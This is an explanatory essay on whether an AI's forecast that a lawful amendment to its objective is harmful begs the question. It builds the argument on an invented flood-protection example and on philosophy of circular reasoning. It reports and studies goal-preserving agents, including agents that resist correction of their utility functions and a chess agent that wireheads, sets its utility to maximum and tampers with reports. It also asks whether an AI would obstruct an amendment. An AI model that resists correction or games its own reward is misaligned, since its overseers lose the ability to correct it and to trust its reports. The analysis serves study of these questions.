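# Why an AI's forecast that a goal amendment is harmful may beg the question

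## What an AI's forecast of harm from a goal amendment contains

An AI that helps run a public service works toward some goal, and under the rule of law somebody has the authority to change that goal. A parliament might vote to make a river-management system count the people it displaces as well as the people it saves. Since the AI predicts the results of its own actions, it can also predict the results of the vote, and it may report that the change will do harm. The members of parliament then have to decide how to interpret the report, because a judgment of harm depends on a standard, and the most readily available standard is the goal they are voting to replace.

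An AI's *objective* is the rule it uses to rank outcomes, written as a function that gives each outcome a number. A *goal amendment* is a lawful change that replaces the AI's objective with a new one.

Governments already use AI for closely related work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) notes that US federal agencies have reported more than 3,600 uses of AI, several hundred of them "high-impact". The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments and flag possible filibusters, according to *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). UNIAN's *Штучний інтелект оцінює рішення уряду, чи будуть вони корисні для громадян* describes a Ukrainian trial that comes closer to forecasting. An AI draws up a table for every cabinet decision and marks its effect on citizens and on business as positive, neutral or negative.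 Oleksandr Borniakov, the acting minister for digital transformation, says nobody can yet rely on the results. However, the system judges cabinet decisions and not changes to its own goals.

### Objectives in flood protection

Flood protection is a convenient example because officials already write down their objectives and the weights they assign to them. When the Dutch government set out to revise its legal standards for dikes, analysts built a model that searches for the investment plan with the lowest combined cost of reinforcing the dikes and the flood damage still expected afterwards. Kind (2014) explains in *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands* that this damage includes harm to people. The analysts valued each predicted death at about €7 million, each serious injury at €100,000 and each evacuation of a person at €2,500, then added these amounts to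 the material losses. This intangible damage made up roughly 30 percent of the total.

Such weights come from asking people what they would give up, not from hydrology. In Kind's example, someone who would pay €9 a year to cut their yearly chance of dying in a flood from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 is paying for a reduction of nine in a million, which works out at €1 million per death. The Dutch figures came from household surveys of this type. *Composite Valuation of Immaterial Damage in Flooding* (Bočkarjova, Rietveld and Verhoef, 2012) describes one in which 537 respondents chose between pairs of imaginary houses that differed in flood risk and local water tax. Their choices implied values of €6.8 million for a death, €92,000 for an injury and €2,400 for an evacuation.

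Lawmakers also amend objectives like these. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which plans federal flood defences, had guidelines from 1983 for judging water projects. Congress ordered a revision in 2007, and the rule that put the replacement into practice took effect in January 2025. *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Implementing Procedures for Principles, Requirements, and Guidelines* (2024), in the Federal Register, gives the rule's history. Several commenters thought that the new rule allowed too much subjectivity in planning, and many wanted to know how to value benefits that have no price. Under the text in force in July 2026, reproduced in eCFR's *Objectives and applicability*, the Corps must strive for the greatest net public benefits across economic, environmental and social goals, and may consider effects that nobody has quantified. Real law is less precise than a formula, so the example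 below is simplified to keep the arithmetic clear.

### An invented example

Suppose that an AI runs flood protection for a whole country. The case is invented, and so are all its numbers. The AI raises dikes, opens floodways, and orders people off land that it means to let flood. Its old objective is the country's output in billions, minus 0.01 for each death, so that a death weighs as much as 10 million in money:

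*old objective = output − 0.01 × deaths*

The national assembly is about to vote on an amendment. The new objective would also subtract 0.0001, or 100,000 in money, for each person whom the AI forces to move:

*new objective = output − 0.01 × deaths − 0.0001 × people forced to move*

A *policy* is the whole course of action that an AI follows under a given objective. Under the old objective, the best available policy, P, clears many low-lying towns to give the rivers room. Under the new objective, the best is Q, which leaves most of those towns in place but results in somewhat lower output and somewhat more deaths.

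| | Policy P (amendment fails) | Policy Q (amendment passes) | Change from P to Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output, in billions | 500 | 498 | −2 |
| Deaths | 900 | 1,000 | +100 |
| People forced to move | 40,000 | 4,000 | −36,000 |
| Score by the old objective | 491 | 488 | −3 |
| Score by the new objective | 487 | 487.6 | +0.6 |

Before the vote the assembly asks the AI what the amendment would do. The AI answers that the amendment is harmful.

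### From prediction to verdict

To reach that answer, the AI first needs a *world model*, its beliefs about what would follow from each policy. Researchers use the term loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that it is applied to video generators and learned simulators as well as to models that predict how an environment changes, and that a world model need not capture everything about its environment. The flood AI's model has to capture at least the top three rows of the table. Those rows are its *factual forecast*, which predicts what would happen without rating how much each result matters. The forecast includes forced moves even though the old objective gives them no weight.

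An amendment affects the country only by changing how the AI acts, so the AI also has to predict its own conduct, which would be P if the vote fails and Q if it passes. This step is easy to leave out. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents that can rewrite their own goals, including an "ignorant" agent that assumes its present policy will continue whatever happens to its objective. An ignorant flood AI would predict P in both cases and report that the amendment makes no difference.

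Next, an objective turns each set of results into a single number. The old objective scores P at 500 − 0.01 × 900 = 491 and Q at 498 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 488. Real forecasts are uncertain, so the entries in the table represent averages over many possible futures. Because each objective is a weighted sum, scoring these averages gives the same result as scoring each future and then averaging the scores.

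A forecast can easily mix uncertainty about facts with uncertainty about weights. Kind's Dutch model produced a recommended standard of one flood in 2,000 years, with an 80 percent confidence interval from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000. The largest source of that spread was the estimate of total flood damage in 2050, where Kind includes uncertainty about the money values themselves as well as about economic growth and mortality. A reader who sees only the interval cannot tell how much better science could narrow it.

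The AI then compares the two scores, which must come from the same objective. Comparing P's old score of 491 with Q's new score of 487.6 would be like comparing a length in feet with one in metres. The amendment loses by 3 if both policies are scored by the old objective and wins by 0.6 if both are scored by the new one. *Old-objective scoring* judges an amendment's results by the objective it replaces, and *new-objective scoring* judges them by the objective it brings in. Both methods use the same prediction of what each policy would do.

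The last step is the report. "The amendment is harmful" is a *harm verdict*, a statement that the amendment makes things worse overall, and it requires both a factual forecast and weights. The flood AI's full verdict would be that the results expected with the amendment score 3 billion lower, by the objective now in force, than the results expected without it. The short version omits "by the objective now in force". An assembly member who hears it cannot tell that the loss of 3 billion consists of 2 billion in output and 1 billion for a hundred deaths, with 36,000 avoided removals counted as zero. She may well think that a hundred deaths are reason enough to vote no, but she would be basing that view on the deaths, which the short version does not mention.

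The Ukrainian trial produces verdicts about as short as this one. Someone who reads that a decree is "negative for citizens" cannot tell how the system weighed, say, a higher fee against a shorter queue. Channel 24's *Будущее без ошибок* reports plans to give the prime minister and the speaker of parliament an AI brief on every bill, with the final decision left to people. How useful a brief is to them depends on whether it shows the trade-offs. A bare verdict lacks what Caputo calls "decisional scrutability", which is outsiders' ability to understand the reasons, evidence, assumptions and trade-offs behind a particular decision. He thinks that AI could improve it by exposing the assumptions on which an agency's conclusions depend, but a bare harm verdict hides the most important assumption.

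Everitt and colleagues define three separate parts of an agent: a belief that gives probabilities for what the agent will observe, a utility function (their name for an objective) that assigns numbers to histories, and a policy that picks the next action. A trained system may not keep its world model and objective separate in this way. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, in a fully observed environment, any agent that performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model, which its policy encodes. The parts also constrain one another. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while the paper's method recovers the world model from the policy and the goal. So a capable general agent contains the factual forecast, though someone may have to extract it.

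### Begging the question

To *beg the question* is to argue from a premise that already assumes the conclusion in dispute. Suppose two flatmates have always chosen where to shop by price alone, and one proposes considering the quality of the food as well. The other replies, "That would be worse, because we'd end up at the more expensive shop." The reply may be right about where they would end up, but it can show that the result is worse only if the listener already agrees that price is all that matters, which is what the flatmates are arguing about.

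A single loaded word can also beg the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the argument that capital punishment is wrong because it requires murdering human beings. Everyone grants that murder is wrong, but not everyone grants that an execution is murder, and the arguer treats that disputed classification as settled. "Harmful" can work the same way in the flood case. Everyone in the assembly agrees that a harmful amendment deserves a no vote. They disagree about whether to count forced moves, and the AI has already given those moves no weight in reaching its verdict.

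The encyclopedia classes begging the question as an epistemic fault, not a logical one, because the conclusion follows from the premise but the argument gives a doubter no new reason to accept it. Similarly, the flood AI's arithmetic is correct, since 488 is less than 491. But P is by assumption the best policy under the old objective, so Q could not have scored higher under that objective, whatever the new weight was. Whether this makes the warning a fallacy is debatable, because the warning also includes predictions about deaths and output that the assembly may not have had.

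### Deciding and advising

An AI can use its objective to choose its own actions or to answer people who ask for its opinion. Much of the formal work on changing an AI's goals concerns the first use. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) concludes that a self-modifying agent will not choose to alter its utility function, because it evaluates the alteration by its current function. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that discovers a bug through which it can permanently set its own utility to the maximum. An agent that scores the future by whatever utility function it will have then exploits the bug at once. An agent that correctly predicts its later behaviour and scores it by its present function declines, because its later self would have no reason to win at chess. They favour this second design, which they call "realistic", but note as a drawback that the agent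 will resist if its designers got the original function wrong and want to correct it.

In the flood case, a decision of that sort would be whether the AI installs the new objective on the appointed day or stalls. The question here is only about the advice it gives the assembly beforehand. An AI can do well on one and badly on the other. It might accept every amendment without resistance but sway the votes with one-line verdicts, or it might give a scrupulous account of deaths, output and removals and then refuse to change.

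The difference matters because scoring by the present objective is unobjectionable for the chess agent but awkward for an AI advising the assembly. The chess agent acts on the objective it has, which is all it means to have one, and it is not trying to convince anybody. The assembly has the legal authority to decide what flood protection is for, and it has asked for help in using that authority. An answer that assumes the old weights helps the members who already wanted to keep them, but it gives the others very little unless the AI also shows them the figures behind its verdict.

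The Dutch analysis was advice in this sense. It calculated which flood standards would cost the country least and found that several of the legal standards along the Rhine and the Meuse were too low. It left the choice to politicians, who, according to Kind, could bring in other considerations. Kind also published the weights, so a minister who thought €2,500 was too little for being forced out of one's home could ask for the calculation to be redone with a different figure.

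## How scoring by the old objective fixes the verdict in advance

The flood AI based its warning on two scores, 491 for policy P and 488 for policy Q. Anyone who knew how the AI chooses its policies could have said which score would be higher before the AI predicted any deaths. In the proof, *V(X)* is the expected score of policy X by the old objective.

1. While the old objective is in force, the AI follows P because no available policy scores higher. So *V(P) ≥ V(X)* for every available policy X.
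2. If the amendment passes, the AI follows the available policy that scores highest by the new objective, which is Q.
3. Q was available all along, since the AI could have left the low-lying towns in place without any vote. Q is therefore one of the policies that step 1 covers, and *V(P) ≥ V(Q)*.
4. Old-objective scoring puts the effect of the amendment at *V(Q) − V(P)*, which must be zero or negative.

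The proof hardly depends on the content of the amendment. The new objective appears only in step 2, where it determines a policy, and the rest of the proof would work for any other policy.

The effect is zero when the amendment doesn't change the AI's behaviour, or when P and Q tie. Suppose the assembly had priced a forced move at 50,000 instead of 100,000, and P and Q were the only candidates. Under that objective P would score 489 and Q 487.8, so the AI would keep P and report no harm. Any amendment that moves the AI to a policy not tied with P gets a negative score.

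That includes amendments with opposite aims. Suppose a rival faction wants to *add* 0.0001 to the score for each person forced to move, because it thinks getting people off flood plains is good in itself. The AI would then adopt a policy R that moves 90,000 people and results in an output of 497 and 880 deaths. By the old objective, R scores 497 − 8.8 = 488.2, a loss of 2.8, so the AI would warn against this amendment too. If forcing people from their homes is bad, the assembly's amendment corrects an omission and the rival one makes matters worse, yet the AI warns less strongly against the rival one.

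In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow reduces the point to a choice between two prizes. An agent called Sia will pick either *a* or *b*, but first she may swap her desires for ones that would make her pick *a*. If she already prefers *a*, the swap doesn't change what she gets, and if she prefers *b*, the swap means she misses out on *b*. So as long as she cares only about the prize, her present desires can never give her a reason to prefer the swap.

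### What a certain warning is worth

An assembly member who hears the warning may still feel that she ought to take some notice of it. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much. In terms of odds it runs:

*odds that the amendment is good, after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the amendment is good ÷ chance of the warning if it is bad)*

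"Good" here has to mean good by whatever standard the member would endorse after thinking it over. If it meant good by the old objective, the definition would decide the vote in advance.

Suppose she starts 60 percent confident that the amendment is good, which is odds of 3 to 2. She knows that it would change the AI's behaviour, so the AI is certain to warn against it whether it is good or bad. The fraction is therefore 1 ÷ 1, and her odds stay at 3 to 2. If she instead heard a warning from an adviser who warns against 90 percent of bad amendments and 30 percent of good ones, her odds would be multiplied by a third, to 1 to 2, and her confidence would drop to 33 percent.

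Someone who suspected that the amendment would have no effect can learn from the flood AI's verdict of "harmful" that it would change something. But the amendment's supporters also want it to change something, so this should sway that person only if they think bad amendments are more likely than good ones to have an effect. This reasoning applies only to the verdict, not to the predictions of deaths and output behind it.

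Perhaps the size of the loss is more informative than its sign. The AI can report "harmful by 3 billion", and a loss of 30 billion would sound a good deal worse. To see what the size depends on, look at the term that the amendment adds. Moving from P to Q spares 36,000 people a forced move, which the new objective values at 0.0001 × 36,000 = 3.6. The total change by the new objective is then −3 + 3.6 = +0.6. The AI switches to Q only if this total is not negative, so the loss by the old objective can never be larger than 3.6. In general, if *D(X)* is the new score of a policy minus its old score, then

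*0 ≤ V(P) − V(Q) ≤ D(Q) − D(P)*

The right-hand side is how much the two objectives disagree about the switch from P to Q. A large loss therefore requires a large disagreement. But the formula uses the objectives only to assign numbers, so it can't show which one is mistaken.

A badly mistaken old objective can produce a very large loss when it is used to score an amendment. Suppose the AI's original designers had forgotten about deaths and told it to maximise output. It might then follow a policy with an output of 510 and 6,000 deaths. An amendment that subtracts 0.01 for each death would make it switch to P, which has an output of 500 and 900 deaths. Scored by output alone, this amendment does 10 billion of harm, more than three times the loss from counting forced moves. Few people would see that larger loss as a reason to keep ignoring deaths.

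### Agents that can rewrite their own goals

The formal work behind the inequality began with a different worry, that a machine able to edit its own code might ruin its own goals. Jürgen Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" was an early design for such a machine. Everitt and colleagues describe it as able to rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

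In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improving systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions, and that almost all of them would then protect those functions from modification. He reasoned that a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future self is still working towards it. He called goal protection a "drive", meaning a tendency that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts it, but he allowed for some exceptional systems that would want to change their goals.

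Bill Hibbard proved a version of the argument in *Model-based Utility Functions*. He showed that an agent has at least one optimal policy that never modifies itself. Other policies that do modify themselves could be equally good by the agent's own reckoning. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's result holds even for an agent that ignores how self-modification would affect its later actions. They set out to prove the stronger claim that *every* optimal policy of a suitably designed agent leaves its goals essentially intact.

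At each step in the model, the agent acts and the environment returns a "percept", which is whatever the agent observes next. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. The agent can make any modification at any time, which deliberately exaggerates its powers. Each step earns a utility between 0 and 1, and the agent adds these up, multiplying each successive step by a further discount factor *γ* below 1 so that later steps count for less.

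Everitt and colleagues compare three designs for such an agent. The designs differ in which utility function scores a future step and whose policy the agent expects to follow at that step. The last column shows each design applied to the flood amendment.

| Design | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | Score if the amendment fails / passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the objective it will have then | either policy | 491 / 487.6 |
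| Ignorant | its present objective | its present policy | 491 / 491 |
| Realistic | its present objective | the policy it will have then | 491 / 488 |

The hedonistic figure of 487.6 assumes that the agent foresees its own switch to Q. Using it means making the muddled comparison of P's old score with Q's new one. The paper's Theorem 14 shows that this reasoning can lead a hedonistic agent to replace its utility function with one that gives every situation a 1. Its expected total is then 1 + *γ* + *γ*² + …, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − *γ*), or 10 if *γ* is 0.9. No policy can beat that total, so the replacement is optimal. The chess agent's bug allows exactly this replacement, and afterwards the agent may care only about stopping anyone from changing the function back. A hedonistic flood AI would likewise rate highly an amendment that awarded 1,000 points to every outcome, including floods.

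Under Theorem 15, the ignorant agent gives the same value to any two policies that differ only in a self-modification at some step. It has no incentive to modify itself or to avoid doing so, so it may damage itself by accident.

Theorem 16, the result that matters most for the assembly, states that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the *original* utility function. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and is considering a successor policy that would act worse after some possible percept. The agent assigns every percept at least a small probability, so a single bad response makes the successor's expected total strictly lower than what the agent would get by keeping its original policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects that successor and chooses only one that acts optimally,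 and the same reasoning then covers the next step. The proof relies on a comparison like *V(P) ≥ V(Q)*, with the rejected successor in the place of Q.

The paper describes limits to the theorem. It covers only the situations that the agent reaches, so the agent might have terrible plans for situations that never arise. It also doesn't rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the state of the board, because the agent could produce false reports of victory without changing its utility function.

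Everitt and colleagues need a measure of performance to call one design better than another. They define performance as expected utility under the agent's *initial* utility function, given a correct prediction of how the agent will behave after any modifications. A realistic agent maximises exactly this quantity, so they call its good performance "nearly tautological". They also say that the definition tacitly assumes that the initial function captures what people want from the agent.

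The assumption is reasonable for the paper's purpose, which is to find out which design will faithfully pursue a good objective once somebody has supplied one. An assembly debating an amendment cannot use the same definition, because its members disagree about whether the initial objective captures what people want. The paper also considers only agents that change their own utility functions, not changes made by somebody else, such as the agent's creator. So Theorem 16 does not predict how a flood AI will treat a vote of parliament, but the method of scoring does carry over to the AI's advice.

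### When the verdict can go either way

The proof at the start of this section assumes that the AI is a perfect optimiser, that a single world model both selects the policies and scores them, and that the amendment affects the country only through the AI's policy. These are all idealisations, and where one of them fails, the AI might find that the amendment does well even by the old objective. Its verdict is then worth considering, because it could have been different.

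Real planners miss good policies, so an amendment can sometimes raise the old score. Suppose that the AI never found P and has been following a clumsier policy, with an output of 497 and 1,200 deaths, for an old score of 485. Under the new objective, it looks for ways to leave towns in place and finds Q, which has an old score of 488, a gain of 3. But if the AI can describe Q before the vote, it can switch to Q at once without the amendment, so the gain comes from a better search and not from the new goal. This exception matters mainly when somebody other than the AI makes the forecast, or when the AI can tell that the new objective would improve its search without knowing what the search would find.

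Using a second world model makes a more practical difference. The beliefs that led the AI to choose P also give P its score of 491. A hydrology institute might run both policies through its own model and expect the floodways to fail more often than the AI does. If it predicts 1,500 deaths under P, where the AI predicted 900, and agrees with the AI about Q, then P scores 485 and Q scores 488, even with the old weights. If the institute had found P ahead, that would also have been evidence, because its model played no part in choosing P.

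The assumption most likely to fail in government is that the amendment affects outcomes only by changing the AI's policy. Everitt and colleagues make a similar assumption, that what the agent observes cannot depend on its self-modifications. They describe this as mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. But a public AI's objective would be set in law, which people can read and react to.

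Citizens might cooperate more readily with goals they helped choose. Suppose residents leave sooner when the AI orders an evacuation, because they know it no longer moves people without counting the cost to them. Deaths under Q fall from 1,000 to 600, and Q's old score rises to 498 − 6 = 492. The amendment now wins by 1 billion under the objective it replaces. The proof fails at step 3, because Q *with willing residents* was not available before the vote. Any reduction of more than 300 deaths would reverse the verdict.

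The AI's report now depends on a fact about the residents, and the AI may know more about that than the assembly does. The member who is 60 percent confident that the amendment is good might think that cooperation has a 50 percent chance of reversing the verdict if she is right, but only a 10 percent chance if she is wrong. A "harmful" report then multiplies her odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.9, lowering her confidence to about 45 percent. A "beneficial" report would multiply them by 0.5 ÷ 0.1, raising it to about 88 percent. A favourable report should also impress members who want to keep the old objective, since it uses their own weights.

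An amendment can also change how other people bargain with the AI. A contractor who knows that the AI will pay almost anything to prevent deaths can wait until the flood season begins and then triple the bill. If an amendment visibly ruled out such payments, the contractor might never try this, and the country could end up with more output and no additional deaths. People's reactions can just as easily make an amendment's results worse. For example, a town that has lost its priority might take the government to court and delay work on the dikes.

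An amendment may also have effects that don't depend on how anyone feels about the new goal. Gallow describes an agent who wants only to press the left-hand button as many times as possible. Each press changes her desire into one for pressing the right-hand button, and pressing the right-hand button changes it back. She can keep her goal only by never pressing the left-hand button, so she serves the goal best by giving it up. More realistically, a foreign lender might offer the country 5 billion on condition that it adopts the amendment. With the money included, Q scores 493 by the old objective and beats P.

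Finally, an objective may give weight to the amendment itself. In another version of the two-prize case, Gallow lets Sia care whether she gets *a* with her old desires or with new ones. She is then no longer certain to keep her desires, but she is still more likely than not to do so. If how much she likes each possible result is drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps them two times in three, because keeping them lets her choose the better of two results, while changing them leaves her with one. The flood AI's old objective has no term for respecting the assembly's votes, but one that did might score a lawful amendment above P.

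### Whether reason requires an agent to keep its goals

The argument so far might seem to depend on the idea that a rational agent wants to keep its goals, which Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish *means-rationality*, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from *ends-rationality*, choosing one's ends for good reasons. People who expect advanced AI to guard its goals usually appeal only to means-rationality, because they want a prediction that holds for any goals. Southan and colleagues argue that means-rationality does not support this prediction, because abandoning a goal does not in itself make an agent fail to take the means required for any goal it has.

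On Monday the flood AI has the old objective and could obstruct the amendment due to take effect on Tuesday, but it lets the amendment through. On Tuesday it adopts Q, and the country gets a result that scores 3 billion lower by the old objective. According to the argument, the AI never failed at a goal it had at the time, because on Monday it had not yet failed at anything, and by Tuesday the old objective was no longer its own. Even if keeping a goal usually makes success more likely, an agent that gives the goal up has not, on this view, made a mistake in reasoning about means.

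The main reply is that the AI makes its mistake on Monday, when it still has the old objective and can see that deciding not to obstruct will lead to a lower score. On this view, it is means-irrational to choose an option that one expects to serve one's goal worse, even if the bad results arrive later. Someone who wants to finish a marathon in the spring, but in the autumn knowingly takes a pill that will destroy her interest in running, acts against her aim when she takes it. Southan and colleagues answer that keeping a goal is unlike other means. A runner who fails for lack of shoes fails at something she still wants to do, whereas someone who has lost the goal no longer has anything to fail at.

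Much of this depends on what it means to have a goal. The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model ranks whole futures by its present utility function, including futures in which it has a different one. If having a goal means ranking futures in that way, the reply succeeds almost by definition. Southan and colleagues have a stronger case if a goal is something the agent intends to bring about, and its requirements apply only while the agent has that intention.

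Philosophers have a similar dispute about instrumental rationality. On the "wide-scope" view, rationality prohibits the combination of having an end, believing that some means is necessary for it, and not intending to take that means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways out: adopt the means, drop the end, or stop believing that the means is necessary. An AI that believed it had to obstruct the amendment to serve its old objective could therefore satisfy the requirement by giving up that objective. The supplement also reports the objection that these options do not seem equally rational, and that dropping the belief seems less rational than the other two. For an AI that advises an assembly, dropping the belief would be the worst choice, because it would mean changing a prediction to escape a conflict.

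An AI that accepted Southan and colleagues' argument might be much easier to govern, because it would see no error in giving up its objective, but its advice would be just as circular. If the assembly asks on Monday whether the amendment is harmful, the AI will use its current objective, compare 488 with 491 and answer yes, however willing it is to change. If the assembly asks again on Tuesday, the AI will use its new objective, compare 487.6 with 487 and call the amendment an improvement, although it has no new information about floods, deaths or forced moves.

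## Whether the forecast really begs the question

The flood AI told the assembly that the amendment was harmful, but it gave no argument. Written out, its reasoning looks like this:

1. If the amendment passes, the AI will follow policy Q instead of policy P, and Q scores 3 billion lower by the old objective.
2. Whatever scores lower by the old objective is worse.
3. So the amendment will make things worse.

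The conclusion follows from the premises, and members on both sides can accept premise 1, which combines a factual forecast with some arithmetic. Supporters of the amendment reject premise 2. Their whole case is that a country can score lower on the old objective and still be better off, because the old objective ignores forced moves. They accept the old score as a measure of output and deaths, and deny only that it covers everything that matters.

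If "worse" means only "lower by the objective in force", as a defender of the AI might say, nobody could reject premise 2, but the conclusion merely repeats premise 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of such repetition from the logician Richard Whately, in which someone argues that free speech benefits the state because it is good for the community if people can express themselves without limit. The flaw in the AI's argument is harder to notice because "worse" can change its meaning. In premise 2 it means "lower by the objective in force", which makes the premise safe, but in the conclusion it means "worse, all things considered", which is what the assembly wanted to know about. This kind of shift is the fallacy of *equivocation*. If "worse" means "worse, all things considered" throughout, the argument is valid, but premise 2 is then the claim that the assembly is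 debating.

### What can be wrong with such an argument

People who say an argument begs the question may mean that the other side rejects one of its premises, that a premise has no support apart from the conclusion, or that the test behind it could only have come out one way. These are separate faults, and some are more serious than others.

An argument doesn't beg the question just because someone rejects one of its premises. Suppose one member insists that dikes make no difference to flooding. He will reject any argument that relies on the AI's forecast of deaths, even though the AI can show him decades of flood records. If his refusal made the argument circular, anybody could defeat any argument by being stubborn. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* distinguishes two senses of "showing" that something is true. *Epistemic* showing requires a good argument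 with justified premises, while *dialectical* showing requires a particular audience to regard the argument as sound. The flood records succeed epistemically even if they fail dialectically with the stubborn member. The AI's warning fails dialectically with the amendment's supporters, but whether it also fails epistemically depends on what supports premise 2.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* (2013) has an example of a premise with no independent support. Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable twins. You see a girl who looks just like Jessica, take her to be Jessica, and infer that she isn't Jocelyn. The inference is valid, but her looks are a reason to think she is Jessica only if you already have some reason to think she isn't Jocelyn. A passport in Jessica's name would support the premise without relying on the conclusion.

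Independent evidence could support Premise 2. Suppose researchers had asked people on flood plains what they would pay to avoid a forced move, much as the Dutch surveys asked about deaths and evacuations, and nearly everyone had answered "nothing". That would be a reason to leave forced moves out of the objective, and the amendment's supporters would have to answer it. The flood AI offers no such evidence, and it scores by the old objective because that is the objective it has.

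The AI might instead defend the old objective by its record. It reviews ten years of decisions, finds that nearly all of them turned out well, and infers that the old objective is a good guide. But if it uses the old objective to judge how they turned out, the record will look good however many people the AI forced to move. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines arguments of this type, which rely on a source of belief to show that the same source is reliable. For example, if we tested our eyesight by checking whether things we had seen were really there, we would do the checking by looking again. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid compared such attempts to finding out whether a man is honest by asking him.

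The philosopher Jonathan Vogel imagined a driver called Roxanne who doesn't know whether her petrol gauge works. Each day she reads the gauge, believes the tank is at the level shown, and notes that the reading matches the level. After many days she concludes that the gauge is reliable, though she has never checked the tank in any other way. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Roxanne needs an independent check, such as a dipstick, and an AI testing its old objective needs one too, such as interviews with the people it has moved.

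The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that nobody in the story doubts Roxanne's gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether it is reliable, so her mistake can't just be a failure to convince a sceptic. An undecided assembly member is in much the same position. She hasn't rejected premise 2, and the AI's argument contradicts nothing she believes, but it gives her no reason to accept the premise.

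### Tests with only one possible result

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* takes up the old idea that an inquiry can support a claim only if it could also have counted against it. In one example, a king has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester, on pain of death, to entertain the court with tales of his conquests, using true ones if he has any and making up convincing ones if he hasn't. The jester obeys, and all his tales happen to be true. Titelbaum argues that it would be absurd if the king could now justifiably believe the rumour, because he knew beforehand that he would hear nothing against it.

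Titelbaum calls an inquiry "no-lose" if it meets three conditions. Suppose that the undecided member will hear only the AI's one-word verdict, and apply them to her:

- Before she asks the AI, she has no justification for believing that the amendment is bad.
- She knows that the answer will not give her justification for believing that it is good.
- She knows that if the amendment is bad, the answer will give her justification for believing so.

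Titelbaum claims that, a few odd cases aside, no correct theory of justification lets an inquiry meet all three conditions. The member's inquiry meets the first because she is undecided, and it meets the second if she knows the proof that the AI will score every amendment as harmful or, at best, neutral. In that case the third must fail, so the AI's verdict doesn't justify her in thinking the amendment is bad, even if it is.

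Suppose the AI's verdict would justify the belief that the amendment is bad whether or not it is. Titelbaum accepts a principle he calls "Epistemic Reflection": if you have justification now for thinking that you will later have justification for some belief, you already have justification for that belief. The member can predict the verdict as soon as she knows that the amendment would change the AI's behaviour, so she could then condemn the amendment without asking the AI. She could condemn the rival faction's amendment in the same way. The principle has exceptions, such as when people expect to forget some of their evidence, but none seems to apply to her.

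Vogel doubted that there is anything wrong with a process that can give only one answer. The process by which you recognize that you are conscious could never lead you to conclude that you aren't, and it is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that the first condition fails here, because you already have justification for believing that you are conscious before you use the process. The condition also fails for a member who already has good reason to accept the old weights. She has justification for preferring P to Q as soon as she sees the predicted deaths and output, so the verdict only saves her from doing the arithmetic.

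Titelbaum's conditions depend on what the inquirer knows. Someone who drills directly above an oil deposit is bound to strike oil, but the drilling is still a fair test if the driller doesn't know the oil is there. Similarly, a member who has never heard how the AI chooses its policies isn't carrying out a no-lose inquiry, and the word "harmful" might reasonably worry her. But the AI would have given the same warning about a good amendment, whereas the drill would have come up dry without oil. Once she learns this, she should stop relying on the warning.

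A predictable verdict can still be useful when nobody disputes the weights. Suppose a clerk tidying up the statute book accidentally deletes the term for deaths. Every member of the assembly wants deaths to count, and the AI warns that the bill is harmful. The members all accept premise 2, at least for a choice between counting deaths and ignoring them, so the argument doesn't beg any question in dispute. The warning also alerts the assembly to a change it hadn't noticed.

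### Four objections to the charge

Every evaluation needs some standard, so it may seem unfair to object that the AI used one. If judging the amendment by the old objective is circular, perhaps judging it by any standard is. The ancient Greek sceptics raised a general version of this difficulty, known as the *problem of the criterion*. We need a reliable method to sort true beliefs from false ones, but to know which methods are reliable, we must already know that some beliefs are true. Similarly, the assembly needs weights to judge a flood plan, but it can hardly choose weights without some idea of which flood plans are acceptable.

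However, the assembly can judge the amendment by a standard other than the one in dispute. Both sides agree that a death weighs as much as 10 million in money, and they can test each objective against cases they agree on. The old objective implies that the AI should clear a town of 36,000 people to gain 1 million in output. A member who finds this monstrous has a reason to amend the objective. The new objective implies that 100 forced moves are as bad as one death, and another member may think that this trivialises death. These arguments may not settle the matter, but neither requires assuming that the old or the new objective is correct.

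Christensen makes a similar distinction in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, where he asks how seriously we should take people who disagree with us. Under his "Independence" principle, I should set aside my own reasoning about a claim when judging how much someone's disagreement about it should matter to me. Otherwise I could dismiss a roomful of experts by reasoning that I am right, so they must be wrong.

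This leaves plenty of evidence to use. In one of Christensen's examples, two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. Neither can treat his own sum as proof that the other made a mistake. But if the first has also worked it out on paper and checked it several times with a calculator, he may stay confident even if his friend reports doing the same. He knows that he was careful and isn't joking, but he can't be as sure that the same is true of his friend. He could have given this reason before he saw the bill. Similarly, the flood AI could tell the assembly how accurate its last twenty forecasts of deaths were. It could not fairly argue that most members are poor judges of flood policy because they favour an amendment with a lower old score.

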